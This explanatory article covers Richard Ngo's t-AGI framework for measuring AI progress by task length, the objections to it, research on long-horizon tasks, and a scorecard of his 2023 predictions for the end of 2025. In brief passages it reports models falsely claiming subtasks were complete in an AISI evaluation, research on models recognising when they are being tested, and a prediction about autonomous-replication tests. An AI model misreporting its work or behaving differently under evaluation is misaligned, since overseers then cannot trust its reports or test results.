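# Richard Ngo's t-AGI framework and his 2023 predictions about AI

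## What a t-AGI is

A t-AGI is an AI system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each task. The time can be any length, such as one minute for a 1-minute AGI or one month for a 1-month AGI. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed the term in 2023 to describe progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people across most cognitive work.

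At the time, Ngo worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, on a governance team that forecast the abilities and risks of advanced AI. He later told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold that he had come there from a job as a research engineer at DeepMind and a year of a Cambridge PhD in the philosophy of machine learning. One of the questions he had been trying to answer was what people meant by AGI. He gave his answer in two Twitter threads, which he lightly edited into a post on the forum LessWrong in May 2023, *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. The thread with his predictions dates from around the end of March, since he counted 2.75 years from it to the end of 2025.

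Ngo had worked out the idea two years before the threads but had not shared it widely. He warned that readers were seeing a biased sample, because he would not have published a framework he had since dropped.

### Why a scale

Many definitions of AGI set a single threshold. Jasmine Sun's essay *agi (disambiguation)* collects several of them. OpenAI's mission refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while its contract with Microsoft reportedly sets the threshold at systems that can earn $100 billion in profits. People who use different thresholds can agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

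A yes-or-no threshold for AGI does little harm while AGI is far away, but Ngo thought it became less appropriate as AGI got closer. He preferred a continuous spectrum, on which he could place existing systems rather than just classify them as not yet AGI. In the 2023 post, he judged that they were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs.

### Two majorities

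The definition contains the word "most" twice. One commenter on the post wanted to know whether a system had to reach the 50th or the 99th percentile of people on each test, and how many tests it had to pass. Another answered that the wording puts both thresholds at 50%. On that reading, the check has two steps:

- Take one cognitive task and give the experts in it time t. The system wins the task if it does better than more than half of them.
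- Repeat this for every cognitive task. The system is a t-AGI if it wins more than half of the tasks.

Let s(x, t) be the share of experts in task x whom an AI system beats when the experts have time t. The system is a t-AGI if s(x, t) > 1/2 for more than half of all tasks x.

A system can meet this definition and still be useless at nearly half of cognitive tasks, while a system that doesn't meet it can be more useful overall. Suppose there are 100 tasks with 100 experts in each, which makes 10,000 contests. A system that beats 51 experts on each of 51 tasks, and nobody on the other 49, qualifies with 2,601 wins. A system that beats all 100 experts on 50 tasks and exactly 50 experts on each of the rest has 7,500 wins, but it fails because it beats most experts on only half the tasks.

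The time limit applies only to the human experts. Ngo confirmed in the comments that the whole point of the framework is to compare what AIs can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a bounded amount. An AI that takes an hour to produce a better answer than an expert gives in one minute still counts as outperforming the expert.

### The six levels

Ngo illustrated the scale at six points, with examples of what a system would have to do better than people at each.

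| t | Ngo's examples |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Trivia questions; basic physical intuition, such as what happens to a string when someone pushes it; recognizing objects in images; telling whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Questions about a short text or video; common-sense puzzles about gears; blurring an image in Photoshop; looking up a fact; justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | Exams and problem sets; short articles; most white-collar tasks, such as a diagnosis or a legal opinion; therapy; online errands; the rules of a new game |
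| 1 day | Insightful essays; business negotiations; new apps; scientific experiments; reviews of scientific papers; summaries of books; skill at a new game or piece of software |
| 1 month | Carrying out a medium-term plan, such as founding a startup; supervising a large project; proficiency in a new field; a new operating system; novel scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The same activity can appear at several levels. Learning the rules of a game takes an hour, getting good at it takes a day, and getting good at a whole field takes a month. Ngo puts most white-collar tasks at one hour because he is counting individual tasks rather than whole jobs. A lawyer may give an opinion within an hour, but the case can run for months.

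The scale stops at a year because Ngo thinks longer projects can almost always be split into parts that someone can do without the full context. His example is the proof of Fermat's last theorem, which took people much longer than a year. He grants that the full context often helps people, but he thinks a higher level would add little if a system already beats experts at every part that takes up to a year.

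A commenter objected that learning a profession such as surgery, or mastering higher mathematics from scratch, takes people more than a year. If an AI could do every existing job but couldn't learn new ones for which no training data existed, the commenter argued, people would still have a place in the economy as new professions arose. Nobody replied, but the objection is a good one, because Ngo's argument relies on dividing long tasks into shorter ones. A medical education divides into lessons, but a student can't hand the fourth year to someone who missed the first three. Ngo's 1-month level includes becoming proficient in new fields, which partly answers the objection, though proficiency after a month is well short of what a surgeon has after ten years.

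### What Ngo left open, and superintelligence

The definition doesn't limit how many copies of an AI can run, or for how long. Ngo suggested that a principled version would be based on the fraction of the world's computing power the system needs. He did not pursue this because he expected that once a system could do a task at all, it would nearly always need only a negligible fraction.

One commenter proposed also specifying the machine's power use in watts and its running time. Someone replied that it would be better to count computing operations, since most of the world's watts cannot be turned into computation. In the course text *AI Safety 101*, markov and Charbel-Raphaël (2024) raised a more basic problem, that enough 1-second AGIs working together might do a one-minute task better than people by splitting it up. Those teams might then combine to handle an hour-long task, and so on for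 longer tasks.

If splitting a task among copies of an AI worked however long the task was, t would mostly measure how well someone had organized the copies. Ngo sets no limit on the number of copies, so a team of them that beats experts at most one-minute tasks counts as a 1-minute AGI. His framework depends on tasks being hard to split below a year and easy to split above it. He expects difficulty below a year because long work requires coherence over time, which means keeping the work directed at its goal.

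Ngo compared AIs with experts because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks. He thought beating "most humans" at chess or coding was not a well-defined or very relevant benchmark, since most humans hardly do either. He doubted that the exact standard for an expert would matter much.

He also predicted that, for any t, the first 100t-AGIs will be far better than any human at tasks that take only time t. For example, the first system to beat most experts who are given 100 minutes per task should be far better than any human at one-minute tasks.

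Ngo added a second number to describe abilities beyond those of any individual. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together on tasks for time t. When he thinks of superintelligence, he typically has in mind a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which could outdo all of humanity working together for a year. Even a (t,1)-AGI has to meet a much higher standard than a t-AGI, because it must beat the best person alive rather than most experts. A commenter pointed out that eight billion people cannot in practice collaborate on one task for a year, and asked how anyone would measure the result. No one could run that contest, but a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI still works as a description of an upper extreme.

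### How the choice of tasks changes t

People's abilities are uneven, and those of AI systems are often more so. For example, a hypothetical system could be very good at programming but poor at vision. It could beat most experts at coding tasks even when they have a full day, and at writing tasks when they have up to an hour. On visual tasks, such as reading a cluttered diagram, it could beat them when they have ten seconds but lose when they have a minute.

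Call these times the system's limits. If extra time never makes an expert worse, the system is a t-AGI exactly when more than half of the tasks on the list have a limit of t or longer. Its overall t is then, roughly, the median limit. Here is the same system on three lists of 100 tasks:

| List | Coding (limit 1 day) | Writing (limit 1 hour) | Visual (limit 10 seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
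| Mostly software | 55 | 25 | 20 | 1-day AGI |
| Mixed | 30 | 40 | 30 | 1-hour AGI |
| Mostly visual | 20 | 25 | 55 | 10-second AGI |

The longest result is 8,640 times the shortest, even though the system is the same. Changing one task can make that difference. On a list of 51 coding tasks and 49 visual ones, the system is a 1-day AGI. Replacing one coding task with a visual one drops it to ten seconds, because it no longer has a majority at one day.

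Another way to count is to test for a t-AGI using only tasks that take an expert about time t. Ngo's examples suggest this method, since they change from level to level. Suppose that 60 of 100 one-minute tasks are visual and 60 of 100 one-day tasks involve coding. The invented system then fails as a 1-minute AGI but passes as a 1-day AGI, so no single t describes its level.

Ngo's prediction about 100t-AGIs implies that such cases won't arise. A day is 1,440 minutes, so by his reckoning the first 1-day AGIs should be far better than people at one-minute tasks. If real systems resemble the invented one, his prediction is wrong and the scale is much less useful.

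### Objections about uneven ability and sampling

One commenter liked the concept for a single task or benchmark but asked how to classify a system that is a 1-second AGI at some tasks and a 1-day AGI at others. Someone replied that the phrase "most cognitive tasks" settles this, since a system's t depends on where it reaches expert level at most of them, but conceded that what counts as a cognitive task was ambiguous. Under this definition a system does get a single t, as in the table above, but that number doesn't show how well the system does at any particular task.

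Steven Byrnes argued that how hard a month's work is for AI depends a great deal on what the person does during that month. In reply, Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but he expected the tasks to become possible closer together in time than someone without the framework would have guessed.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) deals with unevenness by making it a principle to evaluate performance (how well a system does tasks) separately from generality (the range of tasks it can do). This avoids averaging the invented system's coding with its eyesight, but it doesn't give a single number with a plain meaning in human terms.

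Sampling tasks is the harder problem, because any single rating needs some list of tasks. The same reply in the comments suggested a clear protocol for drawing task descriptions from a large language model. This would let two people arrive at the same list, but the list would reflect the tasks the model tends to generate, and there is little reason to think these match the range of cognitive work people do.

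markov and Charbel-Raphaël treated the choice of tasks as an open question and mentioned the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) as one possible measure. The corpus comes from the researcher François Chollet, whose puzzles, as Sun describes them, are visual ones that he designs to be easy for people and hard for computers. A list made only of these would give the invented system its lowest rating. The search for something firmer has gone on since: *A Definition of AGI*, from 2025, is an attempt at a quantifiable framework, on the grounds that the lack of a concrete definition obscures how far today's specialized AI is from human-level cognition.

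Even with an agreed list of tasks, testing would be difficult in practice, as the commenter who asked about percentiles noted. AI systems are very good at learning to pass specific tests, so leaked questions would make the comparison with humans unreliable. The commenter's remedy was to train a system only on data from before anyone wrote the questions. Other tasks happen only once, so they can't be repeated for a fair comparison. A company succeeds with a certain product in a certain market at a certain moment, and nobody can give a hundred founders and an AI that same opening. An AI could run the company better than any human founder and still fail because the moment had passed. This problem is worst for the longest tasks, since founding a startup is one of Ngo's examples for a month.

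### Who took it up

The framework has had its clearest use in teaching. *AI Safety 101* (markov, 2023), a series of posts meant as a complete introduction to AI safety, has a section on (t,n)-AGI right after a list of terms, such as "transformative AI" and "superintelligence", that people tend to use as discrete thresholds. When a reader asked what the section was for, Markov answered that newcomers might expect a sharp cutoff between having human-level AI and not having it, whereas the framework shows a continuous increase. Markov added that it was slightly more formal than definitions in words alone, and asked to hear of anything more precise. Another commenter reported that participants in training bootcamps and students on a university course had used the text and liked it.

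The definition changed slightly in teaching material. In its example of a 1-second AGI, the December 2023 chapter of *AI Safety 101* gives both the AI and the expert one second, and the 2024 revision makes equal time part of the definition. Under that rule, a system that produces better work than the experts but takes longer can fail to qualify, though it would under Ngo's definition. The 2023 chapter also describes superintelligence as an AGI that *takes* one year to outperform eight billion people. In Ngo's version, the one year is the time given to the people, and the 2024 revision corrects the error.

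*What is the t-AGI framework?*, an entry on the volunteer-style reference site AISafety.info, gives the same equal-time rule and makes the same mistake about the year. It acknowledges that there is no consensus on the set of tasks, but rates the systems of the second quarter of 2025 as 1-minute AGIs that are close to being 1-hour AGIs. It then puts 1-hour AGIs a few years away, based on a seven-month doubling time from a report by the evaluation group METR. At that rate, going from a minute to an hour takes almost six doublings, or about three and a half years, which fits the estimate of a few years better than the claim that the 2025 systems are close.

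The researcher Lukas Finnveden also linked to the post in two of his own on 26 May 2023. In one he argued that many mediocre or specialized AIs will come before smart ones, and the other was about automating alignment research. The strategy curriculum of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, linked to Ngo's post in March 2024. The LessWrong post that presented METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete linked to it on 19 March 2025.

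## Why longer tasks should be harder, and how fast the limit would rise

Ngo's scale is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* he gave five brief reasons to expect this. Long work requires coherence, which even people find hard. Long episodes lead a language model into situations unlike its training data. Training on long tasks takes more computing power and more real time. Current neural network designs may also be poorly suited to long tasks, but Ngo put little weight on this because he expected fixes.

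### Coherence and drift

Ngo argued that people still struggle to stay coherent over long periods, even though evolution presumably selected strongly for that ability. It is therefore probably difficult to build.

One commenter asked whether our ancestors ever needed to stay coherent for more than a day. Another answered that our ancestors had to plan months ahead to choose where to live and hunt and how to raise children. In a further reply, a commenter agreed that evolution had long favoured some kinds of coherence, such as lasting attitudes, attachments and memories, but said that complex plans also need abstract thinking, which they thought people had had for only about 50,000 years. If so, evolution has had little time to improve complex planning, and people's trouble with it is poor evidence that it is hard to build. This objection considerably weakens Ngo's first reason, but his others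 don't depend on evolution.

Drift is a problem specific to language models. As a model works through a long task, more and more of the text it reads is its own earlier output, including its mistakes. Its training data is mostly text written by people and contains little text like this, so the model becomes less reliable.

Long tasks would be harder even without drift, because errors add up. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. From this Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived the number of steps H at which a model succeeds half the time:

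H = ln(1/2) / ln(p)

H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes H about ten times as long.

They then tested whether p stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. In each turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total, which takes no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

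To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when all of those answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone had some effect. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell. This also happened in larger models, but not in recent models that reason in writing before they answer. GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Ngo's account of drift thus fits models that answer immediately, but reasoning removed much of the problem, at least on this very simple task.

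A commenter on Ngo's post cited evidence from more realistic tasks in the UK AI Safety Institute's (AISI) May 2024 evaluation update. The institute graded software tasks by how long an expert engineer would need. Two models completed 20–40% of the tasks that would take an expert less than an hour. They completed none of the long tasks, which could take an expert more than four hours and as many as 20.

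On short tasks, the models often made small slips such as syntax errors. On long ones, they started with good plans but didn't test their solutions enough or didn't correct early mistakes, and they sometimes reported a subtask as complete when it wasn't. This is roughly what Ngo's reasons would predict. But the models scored zero on every long task, so the results can't show how steeply difficulty rises with length. AISI later reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success on hour-long software tasks had risen from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%.

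### What it costs to train on long tasks

Ngo cited Ajeya Cotra for the claim about computing power. Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had shared a *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020. In it, she estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that could transform the economy. One of her inputs was the "effective horizon length".

In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Cotra explained this as how long a model has to act before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. That stretch counts as one data point. It might be a single word for a language model, a ten-minute match for a model playing StarCraft, or, for a model learning mathematics, an hour on a textbook problem before checking the answer. Evolution is the extreme case, since an animal's whole life yields one data point.

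If a model needs a given number of data points, a longer horizon makes each of them more expensive. Cotra did not know which horizon would turn out to be necessary, so she spread her estimate over three ranges. Epoch AI, a research group, set them out in a 2022 guide to the report:

| Horizon | Length of one data point | Central estimate of training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² operations | 15% |
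| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ operations | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ operations | 20% |

Cotra gave another 25% to three different ways of making the estimate, and kept the last 10% for the possibility that all of these figures are much too low. The times are subjective, so one second means the time a model takes to process what a person processes in a second, which is three or four words of text. The long-horizon estimate is 100,000 times the short one, and Cotra called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

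The amount of training needed may not rise quite in proportion to the horizon. Hilton (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, varied the horizon in a toy image task. According to a comment under the forum post *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, the number of training samples needed was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon, or a + bh. Lengthening the horizon therefore makes little difference while bh is small compared with a, but doubling it nearly doubles the number of samples once bh is much larger than a. According to the same comment, this result ignores how rarely rewards come in long tasks, which could increase the number of samples needed.

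Rare rewards also make learning noisy. If an agent takes 100 actions and then fails, the result doesn't show which actions caused the failure. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) compared agents trained with limits of 5 and 20 steps. The 5-step agents learned quickly, but their performance later fell and they often stopped too early. The 20-step agents learned much more slowly but eventually became more robust. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), the variance in final results can grow exponentially with the number of steps. *Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?* reports a milder relation on synthetic logic puzzles, a power law between training compute and proof depth.

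Elapsed time is a separate constraint. In one day a machine can attempt a one-minute task 1,440 times but a 12-hour task only twice. Running many copies at once helps, but developers can't learn from the outcome of an attempt until it ends. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *KLong*, where they trained an agent to reproduce research papers. A full attempt took around 12 hours, so they judged it infeasible to train on complete attempts by trial and error. Instead they stopped each attempt at a time limit and raised the limit in stages, which lifted the agent's benchmark score from 55.9 to 62.6. Developers can evidently get some long-task ability without running long attempts to the end.

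The delay caused by the extra compute depends on how fast compute grows. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, would grow 3.6-fold a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report, puts the actual figure at 10.7-fold. Covering the factor of 100,000 between the short and long horizons would take nine years at the rate Cotra assumed, but less than five at the actual rate.

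### Steven Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the length of a task was what made it hard. His example was the string theorist Ed Witten, who could answer many questions in one second that were far beyond any AI of 2023, because he had spent years building up the intuitions. Byrnes suggested adding the condition that the human start out knowing only what appears many times on the internet.

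Byrnes preferred another measure, which he adapted from Cal Newport's book *Deep Work*. Newport asks how many months it would take to train a smart graduate to do a task, and Byrnes replaced the graduate with a person who has read the entire internet. Ngo thought this was a poor measure. A graduate needs no training to finish a long video game, summarize a book or spend a month planning an event, and AI could do none of these at the time.

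Byrnes's main example came from his early design work on a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Over a month or two of puzzling, he built up a large set of concepts specific to that device. If someone then suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately start listing the good and bad consequences, even if the question had never come up before. His quick answer depended on that earlier exploration. Byrnes thought that a model couldn't make up for this by reading more text in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, just as no context window would turn GPT-2 into GPT-3.

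Ngo replied by separating two tasks. The first, spending a month on original lidar research, is a one-month task, which the framework already predicts will need a 1-month AGI. The second, answering the specific questions that one expert has been studying, is not a fair comparison, because GPT-4 probably knew plenty about lidar that the expert didn't. One would likewise have to cherry-pick questions to find ones that Witten could answer and an AI couldn't.

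Byrnes answered that Witten could do the picking himself if someone asked him to pose, and then answer, a question about string theory that no AI could answer. Byrnes considered people's ability to choose which areas to explore important in its own right. Ngo countered that an AI could pose a question that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes called the one-second limit cheating, because GPT-4 would fail Witten's question even if it had a thousand years. Ngo replied that limiting the human's time was the point of the framework.

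Ngo defends the definition well enough in his replies, but he doesn't settle which tasks will be hard for AI. Byrnes expected that AI would soon be able to summarize a 10,000-page book, if it couldn't already, although that takes a person a month. He thought a month of original lidar research was "forever beyond LLMs" and would require new algorithmic breakthroughs. On his view, AI should become able to do different one-month tasks at very different times, and those that require new concepts should come last.

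Ngo expected a shorter gap between AI doing the easiest one-month tasks and the hardest. He agreed that AI would soon summarize books passably, but thought it would take significantly longer to beat the summary a median expert could write in a month, because that summary would also explore a rich set of concepts. A language model that did a month's worth of original research would refute Byrnes, and a gap of many years would count against Ngo.

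### Ngo's growth rate

In his 2023 post, Ngo rated existing systems at one second, close to one minute, and put one hour "a couple of years off". The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who then also worked at OpenAI, asked in the comments when AI would be able to pursue goals coherently over multiple days. In what he called a very haphazard answer, Ngo started from one second, took a day to be 10,000 seconds and guessed that t would grow tenfold every 1.5 years. That put multi-day coherence 6 to 7 years away, or around 2029 to 2030.

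One order of magnitude every 1.5 years means a doubling about every 5.4 months. The time to get from one length to another is 1.5 years multiplied by the base-10 logarithm of their ratio:

| From | To | Ratio | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 hour | 3,600 | 5.3 years |
| 1 minute | 1 hour | 60 | 2.7 years |
| 1 second | 10,000 seconds | 10,000 | 6 years |
| 1 second | 24 hours | 86,400 | 7.4 years |
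| 1 minute | 24 hours | 1,440 | 4.7 years |

Ngo's two statements are roughly consistent if the systems of 2023 started near one minute, but not if they started at one second, because an hour would then be more than five years away. Even from one minute, "a couple of years" is slightly optimistic, since reaching an hour in exactly two years would require starting at nearly three minutes. A one-minute start would also make his estimate for multi-day coherence about 2.7 years too long.

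These differences matter less than the uncertainty in the rate. Ngo said more careful case studies could probably convince him to double or halve the 1.5 years. That would put multi-day coherence about 3 to 14 years away.

### Kokotajlo's accelerating forecast

Kokotajlo rejected the assumption of a steady rate. He expected t to grow by orders of magnitude slowly at first, then faster and faster. He posted a table of t in seconds, and the times below are approximate conversions. The column for Ngo, which he marked with a question mark, was his own guess at Ngo's view.

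| Year | Ngo, as Kokotajlo guessed | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| 2024 | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2025 | 25 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 2026 | 100 seconds | 33 minutes |
| 2027 | 8 minutes | No limit (singularity) |
| 2028 | 42 minutes | |
| 2029 | 2.8 hours | |
| 2030 | 14 hours | |
| 2031 | 2.9 days | |
| 2032 | 12 days | |

The figures in the column for Ngo grow about fivefold a year and pass an hour between 2028 and 2029, well after the date in Ngo's post. Kokotajlo's own figures grow threefold, then almost sevenfold, then twentyfold. They also use a stricter standard than Ngo's "most cognitive tasks", because they are for systems that can do pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks up to the given length.

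He gave two reasons for the acceleration. First, a system that is really good at all 2,000-second tasks, which take a person about half an hour, should need only a little more scaling and tuning to handle much longer ones. Second, such systems could automate part of AI research, which would bring systems that can do 10,000-second tasks sooner, and those systems would speed up research again.

The argument from generalization also challenges Ngo's point about the resources needed for training. Kokotajlo believed that developers could train mostly on short tasks and finish with a bit of fine-tuning on longer ones. He therefore estimated that training transformative AI with 2020 methods would take around 10²⁹ operations. He said Cotra and others had about 10³⁶ in mind because they expected long tasks to require a lot of long-horizon training.

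When a reader asked what evidence would show who was right, Kokotajlo conceded that the two forecasts would not diverge strongly until it was "pretty much too late". For 2025 they differ by a factor of four, which is only about 11 months of growth at Ngo's rate. The t scale is too loosely defined for anyone to measure that difference with confidence. Kokotajlo said he would instead watch for automation speeding up AI research.

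In 2025 he wrote in the same thread that his comment seemed "to be holding up pretty well". Time horizons had been growing, and he thought the trend was plausibly superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Such a trend would favour his curve over Ngo's steady rate, but it would not confirm the values in his table, because succeeding on a set of test tasks is much easier than mastering nearly all intellectual work of the same length.

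## The predictions for the end of 2025 and how they turned out

Ngo made fourteen predictions alongside his framework. Ten were about things neural networks would do by the end of 2025, and four were about things the best humans would still do better. Of the ten, four came true or probably did, and one was wrong. The other five are hard to judge, mostly because of how Ngo worded them. The best humans were probably still better at all four things at the deadline, but AI has since made enormous progress in mathematics, which is part of one of them.

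### The terms of the forecast

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo gave the ten predictions a credence of more than 50%. A commenter asked whether this applied to each prediction separately or to all ten together. The first reading is the natural one. The two readings differ greatly, because if Ngo gave each prediction 60% and they were independent, the chance that all ten would come true was 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

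Ngo's own dates for the predictions were mostly about two years after his Twitter thread, in spring 2025. He extended the deadline by nine months, to the end of 2025, because other people would apply different standards. He described the predictions as mostly intuition, informed by the framework, and said he had used no information specific to OpenAI.

Ngo first predicted that AI would generate coherent 20-minute films, then cut this to five minutes. After his claim that AI would write better plans than any human proved controversial, he explained that he was comparing AI with any one person across many fields, not with the best specialist in each. For example, he expected AI to write better business plans than any one person could, on average, across all the businesses that had hired the consultancy McKinsey. He didn't think this ability would achieve very much, because the best plan is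 often to try something, see what happens and adjust.

Readers turned several predictions into questions on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. The price of a bet shows roughly how likely the traders think an outcome is.

### Any human on any ten-minute task

Ngo predicted that neural networks would beat any human on any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. The forecaster Peter Wildeford set up a Manifold market to settle this, *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, without betting in it himself. He promised to ask for counterexamples in January 2026 and judge them himself. He would count Manifold's users as typical workers unless they relied on a skill that at most a tenth of them had. He resolved the market to NO on 17 January 2026.

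The word "any" appears twice in the prediction, and each use makes it much harder to satisfy. AI has to beat every person on every eligible task, so the prediction is false if even one person does better on one task.

Even an extremely reliable system would probably fail. Suppose a system beats everyone on 99.9% of such tasks, and critics try 1,000 tasks at random. The chance that they find no counterexample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real critics would be more likely to find one, because they would look for tasks that AI does badly.

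One trader made the same point in 2024, noting that benchmarks report average performance while Wildeford's question was about the worst case. Another described adding an auto-save feature to a table at work, which took five or ten minutes only because the trader already knew the company's code. Wildeford agreed that a task like this would count.

Traders on a second market, Manifold's *Neural Nets will beat any human on computer tasks*, found sillier examples. One was typing a best guess at the US president's current location, which no AI is likely to do better than the president. Ngo's wording includes such cases, though he almost certainly didn't have them in mind.

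The prediction is also much stricter than Ngo's definition of a 10-minute AGI, which only has to beat *most* experts on *most* tasks. A system could meet that standard easily and still lose to someone at some task. The NO therefore refutes the prediction as Ngo wrote it, but it is only weak evidence of where the systems of 2025 stood on his scale.

### Better than most peer reviewers

Jacob Pfau planned to settle the claim about peer review by asking Ngo. In Manifold's *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*, he set the standard as the median reviewer at a recent ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. He would ask Ngo about two abilities:

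- **Writing reviews that people prefer.** The conference's area chairs, who oversee reviewers, could rate anonymous reviews for helpfulness.
- **Finding important errors.** People could look for a known flaw in a paper with the help of either an AI review or a human one.

If Ngo thought that AI had passed only one test, the market would resolve to 50%. If he didn't reply, Pfau would use his own credence. Traders put the chance at 73% in August 2025. It isn't clear whether Ngo ever answered or how the market resolved.

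The human standard was not very high. Pfau took a quick look at reviews of papers that ICLR had rejected in 2024 and estimated that more than a tenth made no substantial comment on the paper's content. One trader objected that much of the value of peer review comes from the few cases where a reviewer catches a serious flaw, just as an airport scanner that always reports "no bomb" is almost always right but useless. Pfau replied that Ngo had compared AI with actual reviewers doing their ordinary work. Pfau's reading fits the words "most peer reviewers" better, though a journal that wanted to replace its reviewers would have to take the trader's objection seriously.

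The best evidence comes from Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They collected human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer gave enough evidence for it.

On a measure that combined all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the top-rated human. All three models came out before Ngo's deadline. Papers had about three human reviewers on average, so a model that matches the best of them does better than most of them.

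The comparison may slightly favor the models because Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged almost nine. A person who kept only their five strongest points might score higher too. But even with fewer criticisms, a single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points in a given human review, slightly more than the 25.8% that a second human raised.

The models also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans. They misunderstood the methods of narrow subfields, lost track of long supplementary files and exaggerated minor problems. Their criticisms tended to overlap, so a panel of AI reviewers would give less varied criticism than a panel of people. Kim and colleagues concluded that AI should complement human reviewers, not replace them, but Ngo's claim doesn't require replacement.

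None of this settles Pfau's second test, because the scientists rated reviewers' criticisms and did not measure how often reviewers caught a known flaw. The papers also came from the natural and health sciences, not machine learning. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro with paid expert reviewers of economics and social-science papers, but it used the experts' ratings as the reference, so it could not show that the model was better than the experts. Overall, Ngo was probably right about peer review.

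### The fourteen verdicts

Only the office-task claim has a clear public ruling. For most of the others, the evidence is indirect.

Needham and colleagues (2025) tested situational awareness in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by asking models and people to tell records of tests from records of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University reported in *Counterfeit Connections* (2025) that 19% of US adults had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner. The relevant figure for long plans is Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, which METR's David Rein gave in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026). This means that the model would succeed about half the time on test tasks that take human experts that long.

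In the table, "undecidable" means Ngo's wording leaves no agreed way to check the claim. "Open" means someone could check it, but the evidence here doesn't settle it.

| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Verdict | Evidence and reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Neural networks will:** | | |
| Have human-level situational awareness, such as knowing what they are and how their actions affect the world | Open | Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse than people at recognizing tests, but this is only one part of the claim. |
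| Beat any human at writing effective plans across many fields | Undecidable | A business can't carry out every rival plan under the same conditions. |
| Do better than most peer reviewers | Probably right | Three models matched or beat the top-rated human reviewers in the tests by Kim and colleagues. |
| Design, code and distribute whole apps, except the most complex | Right | Tools such as Replit Agent could build a simple app from a description and put it online. |
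| Beat any human on any ten-minute office task | Wrong | Wildeford resolved his market to NO. One counterexample is enough. |
| Write award-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books | Undecidable | A story that a Chinese professor generated with AI won a prize in a 2023 contest. "Publishable" has no fixed meaning, since anyone can self-publish. |
| Generate coherent five-minute films | Undecidable | Google's Veo 3 made eight-second clips, which people joined into longer films. Ngo didn't say whether that would count. |
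| Pass a 2023 set of tests for autonomous replication, but not defeat strong security | Open | Models improved at the separate skills involved, which doesn't establish that they would pass the whole set. |
| Have repeated romantic or sexual interactions with 5% of US adults, and inspire strong attachment in 1% | Probably right | The 19% in the Wheatley survey is far above 5%, though the survey question was not the same as Ngo's. |
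| Cooperate on complex tasks without any multi-agent training | Probably right | In the AI Village experiment of 2025, agents from rival companies worked together to raise about $2,000 for charity. Outsiders can't fully check how companies trained them. |
| **The best humans will still be better at:** | | |
| Writing novels | Probably right | No AI-written novel had won a major literary prize. |
| Robustly pursuing a plan over several days | Right | The time horizon that AXRP gives for Claude Opus 4.5 is less than one working day, even at a 50% success rate. |
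| Making scientific breakthroughs, though AI will have proved at least one new theorem | Right | Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying certain matrices in fewer steps than any known before. People still made most major discoveries. |
| Typical manual labour | Right | Home robots such as 1X's Neo still needed remote human operators for unfamiliar chores. |

### Counting the hits

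A well-calibrated forecaster who makes ten predictions, each with a credence above 50%, should get more than five right on average. This holds even if the predictions depend on one another, because the expected number of correct predictions is the sum of the ten credences.

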